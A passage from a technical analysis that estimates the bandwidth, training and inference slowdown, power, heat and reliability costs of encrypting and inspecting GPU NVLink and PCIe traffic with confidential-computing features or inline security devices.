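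Encryption itself seems to account for only part of Blackwell's 11% bandwidth loss, because Hopper lost 6% without encrypting NVLink. If Blackwell lost the same 6% for the same reasons, encryption would account for only a further 5.3%. That is close to the 5.6% calculated earlier for packets with 256 bytes of data and one tag each, although the match could be a coincidence.

Asad and Grunseid's tests on four B200s point to a larger loss in some cases. Transfers lost 11% to 12% of their bandwidth when the GPU's dedicated copy circuits moved the data, and 18% when its compute cores did. They report a 10% loss for collective operations, but their measurements imply more. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, or 16%, and all-to-all from 149 to 130 GB/s, or 13%. Even the unencrypted all-reduce reached only about a fifth of the link's speed, so the test probably included many small messages, which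 the fixed overhead also slows.

In the earlier example of training a 70B model, an 11% bandwidth loss led to a total slowdown of 3.1%. Across the range of bandwidth losses, from 5.3% to 16%, the total slowdown would be 1.5% to 4.5%, still within Petrie and Aarne's 5% regulatory allowance.

Yin and Wang also measured encrypted NVLink at 510 GB/s between two B300s, about 45 times as fast as a single process's transfers through the bounce buffer. They had no unencrypted run to compare it with, so we can't tell from their result how much encryption slows NVLink.

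### Training

Three studies measured the slowdown in training and got very different results. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two existing models and found that throughput fell by 18% to 32%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for another confidential-computing vendor, Confidential.ai, trained two models of their own. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) emulated the encryption in software because they had no access to drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs.

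The table shows how long a training step takes in confidential mode relative to normal mode. The figures for Verma and Drean are converted from their throughput losses.

| Study | Training job | GPUs | NVLink encryption | Relative step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | None | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | None | 1.48 |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | Hardware | 1.27 |
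| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | Hardware | 1.42 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense model, 16-bit | 8 B200 | Hardware | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense model, 8-bit | 8 B200 | Hardware | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture of experts | 8 B200 | Hardware | 1.11 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4 | Emulated | 41.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, larger messages | 4 | Emulated | 3.03 |

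The emulated results are much worse because the GPU's compute cores had to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate all the data. The training was data-parallel, and PyTorch split the gradients into many all-reduces, 142 per training step for GPT-2 XL. In a ring of four GPUs, each all-reduce takes six communication steps, and in each one a GPU encrypts one piece of data and decrypts another, for a total of 1,704 cryptographic operations per GPU per training step. Each GPU also processed only one text at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the exchanges.

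Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown by combining gradients into fewer, larger messages. This gave up some overlap between communication and computation, but it made encrypted training on four GPUs 7.3 times as fast as before. They also checked their emulation against confidential mode on a single real H100, and the results differed by 1.3% to 16%. That check covered only traffic between the host and the GPU, so it gives little indication of how well the emulation represents NVLink. The study is better evidence of the slowdown when software encrypts every exchange than of the slowdown from hardware encryption.

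Several factors probably explain the differences among the real GPUs. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, slowed down more than full training in both of Verma and Drean's comparisons. It needs less computation but most of the same launches and exchanges, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. Asad and Grunseid's dense model may have slowed down less partly because its steps were long, at about 14 seconds, and the GPUs did a lot of arithmetic in each one.

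Results from Hopper are the best evidence that the cipher is not the main cause of the slowdown. Full training in confidential mode took 22% longer on Hopper, even though its NVLink traffic was unencrypted. It took 27% longer on Blackwell, where that traffic was encrypted, but the 5-point difference does not measure the slowdown from encryption because the two machines trained different models.

Asad and Grunseid attribute their whole training slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but lost bandwidth alone cannot explain it. Even if GPUs did nothing but exchange data, an 18% bandwidth loss would make a step only 22% longer, less than the 24% they measured for 8-bit training. For lost bandwidth to explain the 16-bit slowdown, the GPUs would have to spend about 60% of every step waiting for NVLink.

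Losing in-switch reduction on Blackwell is another plausible cause of the slowdown. In the 70B example, losing it and 11% of the bandwidth made a step about 16% longer, not far from the 13% that Asad and Grunseid measured with 16-bit numbers. This explanation is a guess, because they do not report whether their unencrypted runs used in-switch reduction.

The paper's explanation for the 8-bit result also looks doubtful. The explanation is that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, which makes communication a larger share of it. But even without encryption, 8-bit steps took longer than 16-bit steps (14.5 seconds versus 13.95). Another possibility is that 8-bit training added small operations and exchanges, each with a fixed overhead in confidential mode.

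### Why inference results range from 1% to over 100%

Running a trained model shows even more clearly how much the slowdown depends on software. After each token, the GPU sends the result to the host. Normally, the host requests this copy and prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode, the request blocks the host program until the copy has passed through the bounce buffer. Although the copy is tiny, the GPU sits idle until the host can launch the next step.

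Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 34% to 39% for an 8-billion-parameter model running on one B200 with unmodified SGLang. This test involved no NVLink traffic. A patched version lets a separate thread wait for the copy so the main program can continue. With this patch, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1% at loads from 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

Yin and Wang of Phala, another confidential-computing vendor, found a similar problem in vLLM, another program for running models. Throughput on B300s fell by 13% to 27% in most of their tests. In one detailed test, 1,138 small copies to the GPU took 1.39 milliseconds each instead of 0.03, which accounted for nearly all of the slowdown. Turning off a scheduling option meant to overlap copies with other work closed 57% of the gap for one model. Their main B300 results also come from single runs.

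Verma and Drean found the widest range of slowdowns. The time between tokens rose by about 1% with software that Nvidia had adapted for confidential mode. With unmodified vLLM on eight B300s, it rose by 49% under heavy load and by 118% for a single request. The slowdown is smaller under heavy load because the GPU does more work for each launch and each exchange.

Good software removes most of the slowdown caused by the host, so the remaining slowdown gives a better idea of the links' effect. Asad and Grunseid used patched software to run MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. For answers of 2,048 tokens, it lost about 3% of its throughput on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. In a separate series of single runs on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1% for 2,048. Reading the prompt requires large all-reduces that the GPUs have to wait for,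 and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

The loss also depended on how developers split the model across GPUs. When several GPUs shared the attention layers, which relate each token to the others, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With a different model whose attention layers were not split, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. This fits the earlier finding that tensor parallelism puts the most demand on NVLink.

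NVIDIA's own test gave results similar to Asad and Grunseid's. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs. Its table lists throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, and only 2 of the 14 settings reach 98%. The normal runs left out an SGLang option meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs, so a fully tuned comparison might show a larger loss.

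On older hardware, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable throughput gap between confidential and normal modes on a single H100, although the larger of its two models reached its limit at a lower load in confidential mode. Because the test used one GPU, it involved no NVLink traffic, and the result applies only to the path between the host and the GPU.

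### What applies to an external device

An external device that encrypts NVLink would cause two of the same losses, because its tags would take up bandwidth and ordinary switches could no longer add up the data.

The launch cost and the extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange should not apply to an external device, because it can leave the GPU in its normal mode. The device also wouldn't need a bounce buffer if it had hardware encryption at both ends of the link, though it would if the host had to decrypt the traffic in software. Petrie and Aarne mention the H100's PCIe encryption as an existing feature that adds latency, but it is a poor guide to a device with its own cipher circuits because software does half of the H100's encryption work.

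Confidential mode also hampers training across several machines. According to Asad and Grunseid, a network card can no longer exchange data directly with the GPU's memory, so everything has to pass through the host. They did not measure the effect, but it could be large. In the earlier example with 64 copies of a 70B model, each GPU sends about 34 GB of gradients per training step. Sending them takes a third of a second at 100 GB/s, the speed of a fast network card, and 3.4 seconds at 10 GB/s, the speed of a bounce buffer. The whole step otherwise takes about 6 seconds. An inline device on the PCIe link could encrypt this traffic without sending it through the host's memory, as long as the device at the other end can decrypt it.

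The confidential-mode benchmarks leave out overhead that an external device would add. None of these GPUs has a second set of SerDes, so the measurements do not include the delay of terminating one link and starting another, the power used by the additional lanes, or the errors those lanes might introduce. They also exclude inspection, since Nvidia's cipher circuits encrypt the traffic without deciding whether to allow it.

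One published prototype, *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), places a separate chip, an FPGA, between the PCIe bus and the accelerator. The FPGA sorts packets by header fields such as type, sender and address. It blocks unauthorised requests, decrypts or encrypts sensitive data, and lets harmless packets through unchanged. Software in the protected virtual machine handles encryption at the host's end, and neither the applications nor the accelerator's drivers need changes.

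The prototype worked with five accelerators from three companies, including Nvidia's A100, and slowed several language models by 0.05% to 5.67%. It is the nearest thing to a measured inline security device, and it gates traffic in every sense used here. The low overhead is encouraging but partly reflects the workload, because text generation moves only a few kilobytes per token between host and GPU, as Verma and Drean note. The A100 also uses PCIe Gen4, which carries 32 GB/s each way on a x16 link, a quarter of Gen6's speed. The result therefore does not show that an FPGA could gate a busy Gen6 link at line rate, and the design does not cover NVLink.

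### Nvidia's claims for NVLink, and the missing tests

Nvidia describes the slowdown from NVLink encryption as very small. An answer on its developer forum, under *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, says that Blackwell has circuits that encrypt and decrypt at "(near) line speeds". This is compatible with the measured loss of 11% or more, because the circuits can keep up with every byte on the link while tags and other added data leave less room for useful data.

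NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across NVLink for a whole Vera Rubin rack, with "high-speed, low-latency scaling". VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, but gave no figure for the effect on speed. No independent benchmark of Rubin's encrypted links appears to be public as of early December 2026. If Rubin lost 11% of its bandwidth, as Blackwell does, each GPU would lose 165 GB/s in each direction at the reduced NVLink 6 speed, which is more than a PCIe Gen6 x16 link carries.

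Measurements of PCIe's own link encryption, IDE, are missing too. IDE and the related TDISP protocol would let the GPU read the protected virtual machine's memory directly, with circuits at both ends encrypting the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the host processor and the GPU must both support this, and that any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic along. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) predicted that Blackwell would gain this support, but Asad and Grunseid report that the hardware and driver support was not yet available on their system.

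Intel says its Xeon 6 processors already support the host side, but the devices and software are not yet available. No published test appears to compare a GPU's speed with IDE on and off, so for now the bandwidth loss has to be calculated from the packet format, as in the earlier table of tag overhead.

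## How much power does the device draw per GPU and per rack?

If an inline device used as much energy per bit as a current PCIe retimer, it would draw about 77 watts for each Blackwell GPU on NVLink 5, or 5.6 kilowatts for a 72-GPU rack. Packet handling and encryption could raise this to almost 130 watts per GPU. Most of the power goes into receiving and resending the signal, which the device has to do even if it doesn't inspect the data.

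### Energy per bit

The device's power in watts equals its energy per bit in picojoules (pJ/bit) times the link's speed in terabits per second (Tb/s). NVLink 5 carries 14.4 Tb/s per GPU, counting both directions, so each pJ/bit adds 14.4 watts per GPU and about 1 kilowatt per rack.

The device uses this energy for its SerDes, packet logic, encryption and memory. SerDes energy depends heavily on how far the signal travels. The experimental die-to-die link in Nvidia's paper on an inverter-based transceiver could use as little as 0.19 pJ/bit to cross 1.2 millimetres. NVLink-C2C, which connects a host processor and a GPU on the same board, uses 1.3 pJ/bit, according to Nvidia. Finn explains that the short distance lets NVLink-C2C use many slow, simple wires with a separate clock signal.

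Nvidia gives no energy-per-bit figure for NVLink between GPUs, which runs over about a metre of copper cable. Finn estimates about 4 pJ/bit, three times as much as NVLink-C2C.

### Scaling up from a retimer

Astera Labs showed a live power reading from its PCIe Gen6 retimer at an Nvidia conference in March 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Working PCIe 6.0 connectivity demoed at GTC* (2024) reports that the chip drew 11 watts under load, compared with 13 watts for PCIe Gen5. A Gen6 x16 link carries 2.05 Tb/s in both directions combined, so the newer chip uses 5.4 pJ/bit. The same calculation gives 12.7 pJ/bit for Gen5.

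The table applies the 5.4 pJ/bit to faster links. Only the 11 watts is a measurement.

| Link | Both directions (Tb/s) | Power per GPU (W) | Power for 72 GPUs (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 2.05 | 11 | 0.8 |
| NVLink 4 | 7.2 | 39 | – |
| NVLink 5 | 14.4 | 77 | 5.6 |
| NVLink 6, reduced speed | 24 | 129 | 9.3 |
| NVLink 6, announced speed | 28.8 | 155 | 11.1 |

Petrie and Aarne say a Blackwell B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, and 77 watts is 6.4% of that. If a whole rack draws 120 kilowatts, including its host processors and switches, the devices would add 4.6%. On NVLink 6 at the reduced speed, 129 watts would be 6.4% of the power of a GPU that drew 2,000 watts.

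Server makers already accept this kind of power overhead on PCIe. Nvidia's HGX H100 board has 16 Gen5 retimers for its eight GPUs, Tom's Hardware reports. If each retimer draws 13 watts, they add 26 watts per GPU, more than twice what a Gen6 retimer on one x16 link would add.

Nvidia wired NVLink in its 72-GPU rack with more than 5,000 passive copper cables, instead of using optical transceivers and retimers, to leave more power for computation. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the transceivers and retimers would have taken 20 kilowatts. Spread over all the rack's NVLink traffic, 20 kilowatts is 19 pJ/bit, which agrees with Finn's 16 to 22 pJ/bit for optical links. Inline devices drawing 5.6 kilowatts would use up 28% of the 20 kilowatts saved.

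Optics have since improved. Converge Digest's *Credo Unveils 3nm 224G Optical DSPs for 1.6T* reports that a new Credo chip allows optical modules carrying 1.6 Tb/s each way to stay under 15 watts. A link with one of these modules at each end would need less than 9.4 pJ/bit, about half of what Huang's figure implies.

### Does the estimate hold for faster lanes?

A PCIe Gen6 lane carries 64 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and an NVLink 5 lane carries 200 Gb/s. Faster signals fade more, so the receiver needs more processing to recover them. A Gazettabyte article on Credo's 224 Gb/s retimer notes that power per bit rises between 112 and 224 Gb/s. The retimer needs 30 filter taps to correct distortion from the cable, up from 21 in the previous generation, and another 16 for reflections and noise. The higher power per bit suggests that 5.4 pJ/bit could be too low for NVLink.

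Published figures for long-reach SerDes at about 200 Gb/s are reassuring, though. Marvell has demonstrated 4 pJ/bit with a 3-nanometre design. *EP47. 聯發科 212.5G SerDes 架構解析* (ytyuted, 2026) reports that MediaTek's 4-nanometre design uses 5.3 pJ/bit, with 3.5 in the analog circuits and 1.8 in the digital ones. MediaTek's design handles unusually heavy signal loss, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

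These figures cover one transmitter and one receiver. A bit passing through an inline device also uses one of each, so the SerDes energy is the same 4 to 5.3 pJ/bit, or 58 to 76 watts on NVLink 5. The scaled-up retimer estimate of 77 watts is therefore plausible for a device built on a leading-edge process, but it leaves almost no power for packet handling or encryption.

Finn also calculates 58 watts for the existing NVLink 5 connection of a Blackwell GPU. Counted the same way, this includes both ends of the link, with about 29 watts in the GPU and 29 in the switches. An inline device would double the total to about 116 watts.

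A device may use less power when the wires are short. Credo's older 112 Gb/s retimer has a medium-reach mode that lowers SerDes power by 20%, according to Converge Digest's *Credo Intros 112G Retimer DSP*. If a device close to the GPU used such a mode on that side only, it would save about 10% of its SerDes power, or 6 to 8 watts on NVLink 5. Power would likely be higher on NVLink 6, because each lane would also need echo-cancellation circuits. Nobody has published how much power those circuits use.

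### How much does encryption add?

Petrie and Aarne arrive at their 3% for NVLink by counting operations. They multiply their 75 operations per byte, a third of which are for the tag, by the bytes per second and divide by the H100's speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. They do the same for memory and PCIe:

- NVLink: 900 × 10⁹ · 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%
- Memory: 3,000 × 10⁹ · 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11.4%
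- PCIe: 128 × 10⁹ · 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 0.5%

The PCIe line in their report mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 × 10⁹ bytes per second, which would give 11.4% again. The printed result of about 0.5% is correct for the 128 GB/s that PCIe Gen5 carries in both directions.

They treat the 3% for NVLink as a share of computing power, energy and board space alike. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 3.4% would be 24 watts, or 3.3 pJ/bit. This is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate, but an operation count is a poor guide to the energy a dedicated circuit would use. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only in its matrix-multiplication circuits, which cannot run AES. A GPU that encrypted its own traffic in software would have to use its slower general-purpose cores, and the emulation by Lee and colleagues showed that this can slow training badly.

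A dedicated circuit also has no instructions to fetch and decode, and some of its operations take less energy than others. For example, one of the four steps in each AES round only moves bytes to new positions, which a circuit does with fixed wiring. Energy use also depends heavily on the circuit's design. *AES and SNOW 3G are Feasible Choices for a 5G Phone* (2017) compares published AES chips that do the same job, and one uses almost 30 times as much energy as another.

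Energy per bit is a better basis for estimating power. In *53 Gbps native GF(24)2 composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator* (Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues, 2011), an Intel team measured a circuit that drew 125 milliwatts while encrypting 53 Gb/s with a 128-bit key or 38 Gb/s with a 256-bit key. *340 mV–1.1 V, 289 Gbps/W, 2090-Gate NanoAES Hardware Accelerator* (Mathew, Satpathy and colleagues, 2015) describes a later Intel circuit designed to be as small as possible. *An IoT Endpoint System-on-Chip for Secure and Energy-Efficient Near-Sensor Analytics* (2016) cites a third design that encrypts up to 620 Gb/s per watt. The table gives these results in pJ/bit.

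| AES circuit | Process | Energy (pJ/bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient design in the 5G phone survey | 90 nm | 0.8 |
| Design cited in the IoT paper | 65 nm | 1.6 |
| Intel 2011, 128-bit key, full speed | 45 nm | 2.4 |
| Intel 2011, 256-bit key, full speed | 45 nm | 3.3 |
| Intel 2011, 128-bit key, most efficient setting | 45 nm | 0.45 |
| Intel 2015, very small circuit | 22 nm | 3.5 |

The newer circuits in the table are not more efficient than the older ones, because their designers had different goals. Voltage is one reason for the spread in efficiency. At 0.32 volts, Intel's 2011 circuit needed 0.5 pJ/bit, a fifth of its full-speed energy per bit, but it encrypted 0.8 Gb/s, so matching one full-speed circuit would take 66 of them. A designer with spare chip area can therefore save power by using more engines and running them slower.

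None of these figures includes the energy to compute the authentication tag. Petrie and Aarne add 50% for it, and doing the same brings Intel's 256-bit result to 4.9 pJ/bit. That chip is 15 years old, and we assume a current process would probably cut the energy by a factor of 2.5 to 10. AES-GCM would then use 0.5 to 2 pJ/bit, or 7 to 29 watts per GPU on NVLink 5. For the H100 examples, the same range gives 0.5–2% of the GPU's power for NVLink, 2–7% for memory and at most 0.3% for PCIe, all below Petrie and Aarne's estimates.

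The circuits are also small. Rambus' *AES-IP-61 / EIP-61 High speed low latency AES-GCM pipeline, 100Gbps* lists a design with 890,000 logic gates that handles 134 Gb/s. Handling an H100's NVLink traffic would take 54 of these circuits. At four transistors per gate, the 54 circuits would contain about 190 million transistors, or 0.2% of the H100's 80 billion.

FPGAs are much less suitable than custom chips. Secure-IC's *AES-GCM Multi-Booster* reaches 2 Tb/s in a custom chip but only 100 Gb/s in an FPGA, so a PCIe Gen6 x16 link would need 21 copies and NVLink 5 would need 144. Measured energy figures for AES-GCM on an FPGA are hard to find. A common rule of thumb is that configurable logic uses ten times the energy of fixed logic, which would put encryption at 5 to 20 pJ/bit. On PCIe Gen6 that is 10 to 41 watts, up to almost four times the power of the retimer. The fixed cipher blocks in some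 newer FPGAs should avoid much of this overhead.

### Inspection and memory

Checking headers takes almost no power. With 256 bytes of data per packet, NVLink 5 carries about 6.6 billion packets per second across both directions combined. Even if each check used 100 picojoules, the energy needed to encrypt 50 to 200 bits, the total would be about 0.7 watts.

The power of the protocol logic and buffers is harder to estimate, because manufacturers do not publish separate figures for it. The closest products are network chips that retime and encrypt traffic in one package. Credo's *Owl 800 MACsec Product Brief* lists such a chip's size, process and supply voltages but not its power. The table below therefore uses an assumed 0.5 to 1.5 pJ/bit for error correction, credits, packet handling and on-chip buffers.

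| Part of an NVLink 5 device | Energy (pJ/bit) | Power per GPU (W) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SerDes on both sides | 4–5.4 | 58–77 | Maker's figure and scaled-up retimer |
| Protocol logic and buffers | 0.5–1.5 | 7–22 | Assumed here |
| AES-GCM | 0.5–2 | 7–29 | Scaled from measurements of older chips |
| Header checks | below 0.1 | up to 1 | Calculated here |
| **Total** | **5–9** | **72–129** | |

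This comes to 5.2 to 9.3 kilowatts for a 72-GPU rack. At the same energy per bit, a device for NVLink 6 at the reduced speed would draw 120 to 215 watts, and 72 of them would draw 8.6 to 15.5 kilowatts. A PCIe Gen6 device would draw 13 to 18 watts, including 11 watts for the retimer.

If the GPU already encrypts its links, the device has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which doubles the figure in the AES-GCM row. Hashing all the data would probably take about as much energy as encrypting it, because the two need a similar number of circuits.

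Analysing all the content takes far more power, because writing every byte to external memory and reading it back moves 28.8 Tb/s on NVLink 5. At 4 pJ/bit, a typical figure for the stacked memory that GPUs use, this takes 115 watts, more than the SerDes. A device that analysed only 1% of the traffic would use about 1 watt for memory. The computing may need little power. Rechecking the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 processing units would take about 6 watts, its share of the GPU's 1,200.

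### Power when the link is idle

A GPU's links are often idle, but their SerDes still draw nearly full power because the transmitter keeps sending scrambled filler when it has no data. The receiver needs this filler because it times its samples by changes in the incoming signal, as Finn explains, and loses its timing if the signal stays constant.

In the earlier example of training a 70B model on eight GPUs, NVLink carried data for about 84 of every 362 milliseconds, or 23% of the time. A device that uses 5.4 pJ/bit at full speed, and draws the same power when the link is idle, would use about 23 pJ per bit of useful data over a whole training step. The cipher circuits can pause between transfers, which would lower their average power from 7–29 watts to about 2–7 watts.

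PCIe 6.0 offers a partial remedy in a state called L0p, in which the link switches off some of its lanes, such as 12 of 16, while the others keep carrying data. If a retimer's power fell in proportion, it would drop from 11 to about 3 watts. The saving would be smaller because some circuits serve all the lanes and stay on. An inline device that acts as a full PCIe port has a separate link on each side and would need to reduce the active lanes on both.

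L0p is most useful when traffic stays low for a while. The training example has 320 exchanges per micro-batch, or almost 900 per second, and if lanes slept between exchanges, the GPUs would have to wait for them to wake up each time. Shutting a fast link down completely would make the wait longer. Credo's 224 Gb/s retimer takes about 10 seconds to establish a link, Gazettabyte reports, because it has to measure the cable and adjust its filters.

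### Heat and space

In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, each tray holds four GPUs that can together draw 4,800 watts. Devices for NVLink 5 would add 290 to 520 watts per tray, and the racks have little room for the extra heat. Petrie and Aarne note that the racks need liquid cooling right at the chips to fit so much computing into a small space. Air-cooled trays would be taller, which would put the GPUs farther apart and require longer cables.

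The heat is also concentrated. Each lane of MediaTek's SerDes occupies 0.75 square millimetres, according to ytyuted. At 200 Gb/s and 5.3 pJ/bit, a lane produces about 1.1 watts of heat, or 1.4 watts per square millimetre. A Blackwell GPU has two dies, each close to the maximum size of 26 by 33 millimetres, so its 1,200 watts come to about 0.7 watts per square millimetre. The SerDes part of an inline device would produce twice as much heat per square millimetre, and the device would probably need its own connection to the liquid cooling.

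A tamper-proof enclosure makes cooling harder. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to remove the heat. The enclosure's wall can run between the chip and the cooling plate, if it is very thin and conducts heat well. The enclosure can also surround the plate, with liquid flowing in and out through protected openings. Or the liquid can stay inside in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. In each design, the inline device adds 6% to 11% to the GPU heat that the enclosure must release.

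A single custom chip would be more compact than existing parts. Its 72 lanes would take up 54 square millimetres of silicon at MediaTek's lane size, and the 144 lanes for NVLink 6 would take up 108. Credo's *Blue Heron Line Card MACsec and Retimer* lists the 224 Gb/s retimer with 16 lanes on each side and a package of 25 by 25 millimetres. A Blackwell GPU has 36 NVLink lanes, so it would need three of these retimers. Each tray would need 12, which would cover 75 square centimetres of board, not counting the wiring and power supplies around them.

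Adding encryption does not necessarily make the package bigger. Credo's Owl 800 includes AES-256-GCM encryption in a package of 23 by 27 millimetres, nearly the same area as Blue Heron's. Both chips have 16 lanes per side, but the Owl 800 runs them at a quarter of Blue Heron's speed.

### Is this within the cost tolerance?

Powering a device that draws 8% of a GPU's power adds much less than 8% to the cost of training, because electricity is a small part of that cost. A device that draws 100 watts, about the middle of the range for NVLink 5, uses 4,400 kilowatt-hours over five years, which cost $350 at 8 cents each. If a GPU and its share of the rack cost $50,000, the device's electricity adds 0.7% to that.

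The data centre also has to supply and cool those 100 watts. If each watt of capacity costs $12 to build, this adds $1,200, or 2.4%. Together, electricity and capacity would raise costs by 3.1%, which is above Petrie and Aarne's 1–2% for typical scenarios but within their 5% for regulatory requirements. These prices are assumptions, and the 3.1% excludes the cost of the device itself.

The result is less favourable where power is scarce. If a site's grid connection is fixed and fully used by 120-kilowatt racks, adding 7.2 kilowatts to each rack would mean running 5.7% fewer of them. If instead the rack cannot take any more heat, each GPU's power has to drop from 1,200 watts to 1,100. A chip's power rises roughly with the cube of its clock speed when voltage rises too, so the GPU would run about 3% slower, or about 6% slower if only half of its power followed that rule.

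Power and slowdown also count against the same regulatory allowance. The 70B training example took 3.1% longer with inline devices and an 11% loss of bandwidth. Electricity and capacity add another 3.1%, bringing the total to over 6%, which exceeds the allowance even without the cost of the chips. A PCIe Gen6 device drawing 15 watts would add only about 0.5% for power.

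## Does another device make links fail more often?

An inline device would add few bit errors, but it could stop training jobs more often. On PCIe Gen6, a second link segment would raise the bandwidth lost to errors from about 0.05% to at most 0.14%. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one device would fail roughly every one to four days, and each failure could stop the whole job. The devices could also stop the job every few minutes by wrongly blocking legitimate traffic.

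A bit error damages some data, which the link repairs in less than a microsecond. A link failure takes the link down until it restarts or a technician fixes it. A device failure requires a replacement. In a wrongful block, a working device stops traffic it should have allowed. Operators already track some of these separately. NVIDIA's network cards, for example, have one counter each for bit errors, link restarts and ports that go down.

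### How PCIe Gen6 repairs bit errors

Older PCIe generations aim for at most one wrong bit in a trillion. Gen6 cannot meet that target because it uses four-level signalling. Das Sharma's *PCI Express 6.0* sets the limit at one "first error" per million bits. A first error is the first wrong bit in a burst. Bursts occur because a receiver that misreads one bit often misreads the next few.

At this limit, a x16 link has about a million first errors per second in each direction. Light error correction repairs nearly all of them. It divides each flit into three groups of bytes and can repair one byte per group. Synopsys' *PCIe 6.0 Verification of FEC and CRC* (2022) explains that consecutive bytes on a lane belong to different groups, so a burst of up to 16 bits damages at most one byte in each.

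Two bursts in the same flit are usually too much for this code and cause a replay. Das Sharma calculates that this happens to 5 flits in a million. With one flit every 2 nanoseconds, the cost is:

- 500,000,000 flits per second · 5/1,000,000 = 2,500 replays per second
- 2,500 · 200 ns = 0.5 milliseconds per second, or 0.05% of the bandwidth

The 200 nanoseconds cover the time to request and resend everything from the damaged flit onwards. PCIe 6.0 also lets the sender resend only the damaged flit, which reduces the loss.

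Undetected link errors are extremely rare because the check code catches any damage of up to 8 bytes and misses worse damage about once in 2⁶⁴ cases. However, the code only protects data between ports. A device that acts as a full PCIe port removes the check code on arrival and calculates a new one before sending the data on. If a bit flips in the device's buffer before then, the new code will match the corrupted data, so the next port won't detect the error. The device therefore needs its own error-correcting memory.

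### When does a second segment help?

The number of replays rises steeply with the error rate, because a replay usually takes two bursts. The replay probabilities in the table are Das Sharma's for a x16 link, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| First errors per bit | Replays per second, each direction | Bandwidth lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 25 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 0.05% |
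| 1 in 100,000 | 247,000 | 4.9% |

A full-port device creates a second segment with its own errors and replays. If both segments are at the limit, the total doubles to 5,000 replays per second, and the loss is at most 0.1%. A retimer does worse because it passes errors on without repairing them, so bursts from both segments can end up in the same flit. This makes replays almost three times as frequent and raises the loss to 0.14%.

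But the device also sends out a fresh signal, which can lower the error rate on each segment. Total replays fall if each segment's error rate is less than about 60% of the original path's with a full-port device, or less than half of it with a retimer.

A small improvement in the signal is enough to do this. If the noise is random and follows a bell curve, a signal with 10% more margin has roughly a tenth as many errors. Splitting a long, weak path near the middle should therefore reduce replays considerably. A device close to one end helps much less, because the other segment is nearly as long as the original path.

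### Connectors and copper

On NVLink, a device near the GPU leaves most of the signal's path unchanged, including about a metre of passive copper cable. Putting the device on a separate card could make the path worse, because every connector and every extra centimetre of board weakens the signal.

Suppose an added connector weakens the signal by one decibel, or 11% of its amplitude, on a link with one first error per million bits. With the same bell curve, errors would become more than ten times as frequent. If NVLink repaired errors the way PCIe Gen6 does, replays would become about a hundred times as frequent and take up about 5% of the bandwidth. Stronger filtering in the receiver might recover part of this loss. Nvidia does not publish NVLink's error rates or how much signal loss the link tolerates, so an outsider cannot calculate the real effect.

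The location of the connector matters too. The signal travels only a few centimetres between the GPU and the device, so it can tolerate some loss there. Between the device and the switch, the connector weakens a signal that already has to cross the long cable. Connectors also reflect part of the signal. NVLink 6 sends data both ways over the same wires, so reflections return to the sender and overlap with the data it is receiving.

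SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia put much effort into fixing problems with Blackwell's copper backplane, which connects GPUs to switches. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists backplane downtime among the topics of its reliability analysis.

### Failures in real clusters

Field studies show how often existing links fail, although they count failures differently. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. PCIe devices caused 18.0% of the interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 5.3%. The PCIe category includes storage drives with a firmware bug, and NVLink has no separate category.

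Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures across 504 Blackwell GPUs over 55 days. NVLink errors accounted for 5 of them, more than any other specific cause. In another 2, a GPU "fell off the bus", meaning the host could no longer reach it over PCIe.

The longest record of link errors comes from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,987 NVLink errors on 848 older GPUs over 855 days, and 31 cases in which a GPU became unreachable over PCIe. One in seven of the NVLink errors affected at least two GPUs.

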